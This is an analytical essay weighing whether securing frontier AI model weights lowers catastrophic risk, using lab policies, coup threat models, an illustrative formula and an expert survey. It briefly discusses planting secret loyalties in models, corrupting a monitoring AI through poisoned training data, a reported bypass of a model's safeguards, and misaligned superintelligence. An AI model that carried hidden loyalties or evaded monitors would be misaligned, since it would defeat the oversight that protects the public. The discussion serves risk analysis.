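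According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing development when a model reached the Critical level. That promise had an effect, since OpenAI paused some training when Astra came close. But the company is now rewriting the framework, so the next model may face different rules. In 2025 Google DeepMind's policy, like those of the other two companies, allowed exceptions if a competitor was less careful.

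These exceptions are a reason to doubt that a leader will slow down, but they also mean that security can help, because a company that will pause only if its rivals can't overtake it has more reason to pause when they can't steal its models. Security removes the excuse that foreign thieves could catch up, though the company can still say that American competitors could do so without stealing anything.

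An agreement could deal with the American competitors. In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories, and their companies both endorsed the letter. The signatories accept that no lab can risk easing off alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Endorsing such a letter is easy, since it commits a company to nothing until a government acts, but it would be awkward for a company that endorsed it to oppose a law that did what it asked.

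Anthropic promises in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* to publish proposals by 15 January 2027 for how governments could limit the speed of AI development, or to explain why it decided not to. It argues that automated research could outpace both safety measures and governments, making speed itself a risk.

Axios reported that in August 2026 the federal government's review process for AI companies was voluntary and its details weren't public. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they would work with METR on an outside review of what went wrong, according to Nolan. Adler's kind of slowdown would need a way to check whether a company that claims to have paused really has. A review of past incidents doesn't require a company to slow down, but an outside reviewer with enough access could eventually do that checking.

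### A secure lead as a route to power

A leader could use a secure lead to seize power, which would be worse than wasting it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, do this. Coups and dictatorships have always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and those people can refuse, but a leader with enough capable AI systems might not need them.

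They describe several ways this could happen. The head of a company or government could build AI systems that are openly loyal to that person. Someone could train a model with a secret loyalty, which the model would keep as it spread through the army and the civil service. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

A secure lead makes that last danger greater, because security keeps access exclusive. But a leak seems unlikely to improve matters, even for someone who fears a power grab by the leader more than foreign thieves. The copy would probably go to a foreign state or a criminal group, and neither has much interest in protecting another country's democracy. A government that wants several groups to have access can instead give the courts, the legislature and independent researchers use of the same models.

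It can be hard to tell whether a leader is using its power for safety or simply using it. The plan for a careful company lists ways to keep competitors from building a misaligned superintelligence. These include sharing a cheap alignment method and getting the government to regulate everybody, but also sabotaging the competitors and, in the extreme case, taking over the world. A company that did either of these last two things might sincerely say it was using its lead for safety.

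People usually reply that good security also restrains the leader. Davidson and colleagues recommend strong security because it makes planting a secret loyalty in a model, or using a version without safeguards, harder for an insider. Many measures that stop a spy on the staff, such as requiring several people to approve a change to the weights, would also stop an ambitious manager.

Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate top research teams, companies restrict what every insider can do with it, "up to and including the company's CEO". This is one of the recommendations Anthropic doesn't promise to follow if other companies don't. It also plans to have AI search its development records for signs of spies and saboteurs, but this would help only if executives couldn't switch off the search or hide the results.

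So the reply works for only some kinds of security. Suppose a lab requires two people to approve any copying of the weights, and both report to the chief executive. The rule would stop a spy who had recruited one of them, but it wouldn't do much to stop the chief executive, who could replace either person. A lab could reach SL5 against foreign states and still have this weakness. Secrecy might make it worse, since fewer people would know what the newest model can do or what the leadership is doing with it.

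Restraining a lab's leaders requires someone they can't dismiss who can see the records and object, such as an independent board, an outside auditor or a court. Anthropic has committed to placing independent evaluators inside the company, with more access than outside testers usually get. It planned to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support this and protect the evaluators' independence.

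The same problem arises if a government takes over the lab. Some people want to plan for nationalisation so that control doesn't pass to whichever president is in office. They suggest a less partisan body, like the Federal Reserve, as a model. Others would prefer an international project. Either arrangement would need staff who can inspect the models and refuse an order, and those staff would need access that the lab's security rules are otherwise meant to deny.

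## How the answers combine into a rank for security

Two people can agree on most of these beliefs and still rank security very differently, because one disagreement can outweigh everything they agree on. Rough numbers make it easier to see which disagreements matter that much.

### A formula with invented numbers

Suppose someone is deciding whether to pay for a security programme at a leading lab. The programme lowers the risk of catastrophe by roughly

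(q0 − q1) × [L × (u × r + h) − c] − s

The formula is only an illustration, and all the numbers in it are invented. Risks are in percentage points.

| Input | Meaning | Base case |
|---|---|---|
| q0 | Chance of theft without the programme | 0.6 |
| q1 | Chance of theft with it | 0.3 |
| L | Months of lead that a theft would erase | 8 |
| u | Share of the lead that the leader spends on safety | 0.5 |
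| r | Risk removed by each month spent on safety | 1 |
| h | Risk added by each month that an extra holder has the model | 0.2 |
| c | Risk from a stronger race or concentrated power if the lead is secure | 1 |
| s | Risk from slower safety research | 0.2 |

In the base case, a leader with a secure lead spends four of its eight months on safety, which removes 4 points of risk. Preventing an extra actor from holding the model for eight months removes another 1.6 points. A stronger race and more concentrated power add 1 point, leaving a net reduction of 4.6 points. The programme changes the outcome only in the 30% of cases where a theft would otherwise have succeeded, so its expected benefit is about 1.4 points. Slower safety research adds 0.2 points of risk whether or not anyone tries to steal the model, so the programme removes about 1.2 points overall.

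Now suppose the lead is only four months and the leader would spend none of it on safety. Preventing a theft then removes 0.8 points of risk by keeping out the extra holder but adds 1 point through the race. Including the harm to safety research, the programme adds about 0.3 points of risk overall.

Someone else might accept every number in the base case except q1, because they think a state would still have a 55% chance of stealing the model. For them, the harm to safety research nearly cancels out the benefit, so the programme removes about 0 points.

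A security programme can remove some risk and still be a poor use of money. Suppose another project of equal cost, perhaps in alignment research, would remove 0.5 points. With the other base values unchanged, the security programme would remove more risk than that project only if the leader would spend more than about 22% of its lead on safety, or roughly seven weeks of the eight months. OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer of 2026 would be about 6% of that lead, and at that share the programme removes only about 0.1 points.

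The value of the other project depends on who is choosing, so two people could agree on every number in the table and be right to choose different jobs. An experienced security engineer might achieve very little in alignment research, as might many alignment researchers in security. In *AI security*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours recommends security work to people who have experience in it or can build it quickly, and thinks it may be the most useful career open to them.

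### How far each belief can move

The next table changes one belief at a time and keeps the others at their base values.

| Belief | Base case | Security beats the other project if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of theft | 30 points | above about 15 points |
| Lead that a theft would erase | 8 months | above about 4.8 months |
| Share of the lead spent on safety | 50% | above about 22% |
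| Risk removed per month of safety work | 1 point | above about 0.43 points |
| Risk from racing and concentrated power | 1 point | below about 3.3 points |
| Risk from slower safety research | 0.2 points | below about 0.9 points |

The published estimates of the lead fall on both sides of 4.8 months, so people could disagree about the rank just because they trust different benchmarks. By contrast, security would still rank higher even if an extra holder caused no harm, because the other base values are favourable enough.

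Several beliefs multiply each other, so mild pessimism about a few of them lowers the result sharply. The programme removes about 0.5 points if someone halves only the fall in the chance of theft, 0.3 if they halve only the lead, and 0.6 if they halve only the share spent on safety. If they halve all three, the result is slightly below zero.

A security programme that barely lowers the chance of theft does little to reduce risk, however optimistic the other beliefs are. Even if the leader has a two-year lead and would use all of it for safety, a programme that lowers the chance of theft by one percentage point reduces risk by less than 0.1 percentage points.

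*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* makes a similar criticism of Google's 2025 safety plan, which works only if at least eight conditions all hold. If each condition were 90% likely and they were independent, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. The case for using security to buy time has five premises, and someone who is 80% sure of each should be only 33% sure of all five, again assuming independence. The post argues for plans that can succeed in several different ways. Security can do this to a small extent, because keeping a model from terrorists does some good even if the leader wastes its lead.

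### What the formula leaves out

Timelines affect the formula through q1 rather than a separate term, because a programme that finishes after the dangerous model arrives may not lower the chance of theft.

It also treats the beliefs as separate, though some depend on each other. Suppose someone thinks the lead is equally likely to be four or 12 months, and that the leader is equally likely to spend none or 80% of it on safety. If the leader would spend the 80% only when the lead is long, the programme removes about 1.4 points on average. If it would do so only when the lead is short, perhaps because a close rival reminds everyone of the danger, the average is just under 0.5. The average lead and the average share are the same in both cases, but security beats the other project only in the first.

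Beliefs about theft and about how a leader uses its lead also affect each other. A secure lead gives the leader more room to slow down, but as *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* notes, the leader also gives up almost nothing by slowing down early when its rival depends on leaks. The formula would then count the stolen lead as lost safety time, even though the labs could recover some of that time by slowing down.

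The same measures also determine both the effect on theft and the burden on safety research. A lab can't assume it will get both the protection of a completely isolated network and the convenience of an ordinary one. But Brundage points out that security tools sometimes make work easier, as single sign-on did by letting people use one login for many services.

Another omission is tampering, which may be easier than theft, according to *Implications of the AI security gap*, a 2025 post by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. A lab can restrict what leaves an isolated network, because the useful results of an experiment are often small. Restricting what enters is harder, because training needs so much outside data. An attacker could use that data to corrupt the AI that monitors a more powerful model for bad behaviour. The post argues that attackers will probably be less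 interested in sabotage than in theft, but that a programme that stops only theft could leave a lab open to catastrophe.

Campaigning for security uses up political capital as well as money. Astral Codex Ten argues, in the debate over open-weight models, that safety advocates should save their political capital for dangers that would arrive without warning. Governments are slow to prepare for a threat but react strongly after the first small disaster, so on this view the hacking and weapons risks can mostly wait. This argument works less well for theft. A lab might never learn that a state had copied its model, so there might be no small disaster to prompt a reaction.

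Finally, the numbers are for one additional programme, so they change as other people do more. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* noted that people worried about extinction were paying little attention to information security at the time. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish said Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time people to a few dozen and planned to double soon. The company has since assigned far more people to security. If the easiest work is done, another engineer will probably reduce the chance of theft by less than the first few did, though stronger attackers could create new easy work.

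### Five combinations of beliefs

Each row below starts from the base case and changes only the inputs shown. The ranks assume that the other project still removes 0.5 points, though someone with very different beliefs might also value that project differently.

| Combination | Changed inputs | Risk removed | Rank for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long lead that a lab can defend | L = 12, q1 = 0.2 | 2.8 | High |
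| Extra holders are the main danger | u = 0, h = 1 | 1.9 | High |
| A state nearly always gets in | q1 = 0.55 | 0.0 | Low |
| Alignment needs many years | r = 0.1 | 0.1 | Low without a treaty |
| Rivals catch up soon anyway | L = 4 | 0.3 | Medium to low |

Aschenbrenner is close to the first row. In the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that without secure weights "we're just building AGI for the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). He also warns that new weapons invented by a superintelligence would spread to dozens of rogue states, so his case for security doesn't depend only on the leader using its lead well. Brundage is also close to the first row, but he would protect mainly the weights, which makes the programme cheaper and more likely to work but preserves less of the lead.

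*Implications of the AI security gap* is closer to the second row. It predicts that if timelines are short, several groups in China and the West will be less than a year behind the first group to build AGI. Security still matters because it reduces the number of groups that have the model, even if it can't stop the best spies.

The post predicts that this wouldn't be enough, and that only strong intervention by the US government would stop AGI from spreading. The government would most likely start its own project or join forces with one company, and stop the others. The post therefore advises labs to build the infrastructure for tight security early, so that the government will see them as a suitable partner. That is a reason for a company to rank security high even if it couldn't keep its lead for long, though it's less persuasive to someone who doesn't want the government to choose a winner.

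The security doomers and Muffett belong in the third row. Someone in this position would do better to prepare for what happens after a theft, but might still support cheap measures against criminals.

People who think alignment needs many years tend to care more about a treaty than about any one lab's lead. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says he thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions, because progress would be too fast for people to understand what the AIs were doing. He proposes Plan A, the joint slowdown with China.

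In the fourth row, the problem takes ten years to solve, so half of an eight-month lead does little to help. But a treaty that slowed development for ten years would give security much more to protect. So someone who wants a treaty might rank security well below diplomacy and ways to verify compliance this year, but much higher once governments start to negotiate seriously.

### Putting resilience first

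People in the last row are the most likely to rank societal resilience above security. Resilience means being able to withstand attacks and accidents when dangerous AI is widely available, for example by fixing software quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it "must become central". They take advanced AI seriously as a transformative technology, but they expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences other than aligning the models and keeping them from spreading.

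If open models will match a lab's best model in four months, the security programme in the example removes about 0.3 points and ranks below a resilience project that removes 0.5. Supporters of this view add that the harm from hacking depends mostly on what the attacker's model can do, not on how it compares with the best American model. A hospital with unpatched software is no safer when the attacker's model is six months behind the best one. The lead helps the hospital only if somebody uses those months to find and fix its weaknesses.

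Security and resilience can compete for money but also help each other. If the leader gives defenders early access to its model, they can fix more software with each month of lead, which makes the lead more valuable. But if society becomes much better at withstanding attacks, each extra holder of the model is less dangerous, which makes preventing theft less valuable.

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, makes the stronger claim that restricting access to powerful models diverts attention and money from resilience. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, while tightening control over frontier models. The proposal shows that governments don't automatically use the time they gain from restrictions to improve their defences,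 much as a leading lab might not use its lead to work on safety. It doesn't show that the restrictions caused the proposed cut.

Resilience also has limits. The Stimson Center itself points out that the people who patch software often can't keep up with the flaws already reported, and AI will find many more. Some attacks, such as the release of an engineered virus, are much harder to withstand than a hacked website. Someone who mainly fears a misaligned superintelligence has little reason to think better patching would stop it. The resilience-first view is strongest for dangers from models that will soon be public, and weaker for dangers from an unreleased model that a state could use to automate AI research.

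### What researchers said about importance and tractability

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on where experts would spend the next dollar. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to assess 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security. Only 53 took part, between December 2024 and March 2025, and the survey encouraged them to rate only areas they knew.

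The respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 on two statements. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get each area's "promise", out of a maximum of 25, and ranked the 76 areas with enough ratings.

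| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 | 4 |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.7 | 23 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.6 | 31 |
| Data centre security | 4.14 | 3.43 | 14.2 | 34 |
| Supply chain security | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.7 | 41 |
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 | 44 |

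Confidential computing means protecting data even while a chip is using it. The respondents thought most of these security areas were about as important as monitoring AI agents, which ranked fourth. Access control tied for third in importance among all 76 areas. Security ranked lower overall than it did on importance because the respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much.

That doubt is reasonable, since one data centre built to the highest standard would cost tens of billions of dollars. This cost also explains most of the apparent conflict with Ladish's view that security is highly tractable, because a problem that needs no new science can still need a thousand times more money than the survey offered. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting several years for these areas and suggest that governments fund them. A charity with $10 million and a government with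 $10 billion could therefore rank security differently even if they used the same scores.

The exact ranks don't deserve much trust. Only four people rated weight security, and the area would have moved from 31st to 22nd if one of them had scored its tractability one point higher. Data centre security had the third-largest disagreement of any area. Among the 43 respondents who described their background, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science, and only one was primarily affiliated with government. The survey left out governance, so its ranks can't be used to compare security with a treaty. It also predates the AI hacking results of 2026, which might have raised the scores for security or made the problem look more hopeless.

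### Disagreements about facts and about power

Some of the formula's inputs are factual questions, such as whether a programme halves a state's chance of success, even if nobody can answer them yet. But c and h also depend on who someone thinks should hold powerful AI, so people who agree on every fact can still choose different values for c and h.

Suppose two people agree that preventing a theft makes it ten percentage points more likely that one company will dominate the world. One thinks such domination would be a tenth as bad as the catastrophe they both fear, and the other thinks it would be half as bad. If they ignore any effect on the race, the first should set c at 1 and the second at 5. In the base case, the programme then removes 1.2 points of risk by the first person's estimate and none by the second's, and better evidence about hackers wouldn't bring those estimates much closer.

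Jordan's argument that security speeds up the race is different, because it depends on a prediction about how companies and governments will behave. If investment didn't respond to the risk of theft, he would have a reason to lower c, but someone who objects to one company having so much power would not.

The Stimson Center's argument is largely about power. On 12 June 2026, after Amazon alerted officials to a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable model, the White House barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Complying was so complicated that Anthropic withdrew both models entirely. The Center worries that a government could use such controls to punish companies it dislikes, and that Washington could cut off other countries' access to American AI whenever it chose.

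That objection concerns who may use a model, and a lab can guard the model file strictly while selling access to almost everyone. Someone who agrees with the Stimson Center could consistently support both strong protection against theft and broad public access. This compromise wouldn't satisfy people who think users should own their AI. Astral Codex Ten describes the choice as between being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs", because a company can change or withdraw a model it runs for its customers but can't take back one they have downloaded.

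National loyalty also affects the answer. Aschenbrenner thinks it would be a disaster for the Chinese government to have the best American model, even if it handled the model carefully. A Chinese official might say the same about an American monopoly. Asking someone how they would rank security if the leading lab were Chinese and the thief American can help show what their rank depends on. If they would still want the lab to stop the theft, they are probably worried about careless developers or how many actors have the model. If they would want the theft to succeed, their rank depends at least partly on which country they think should lead.
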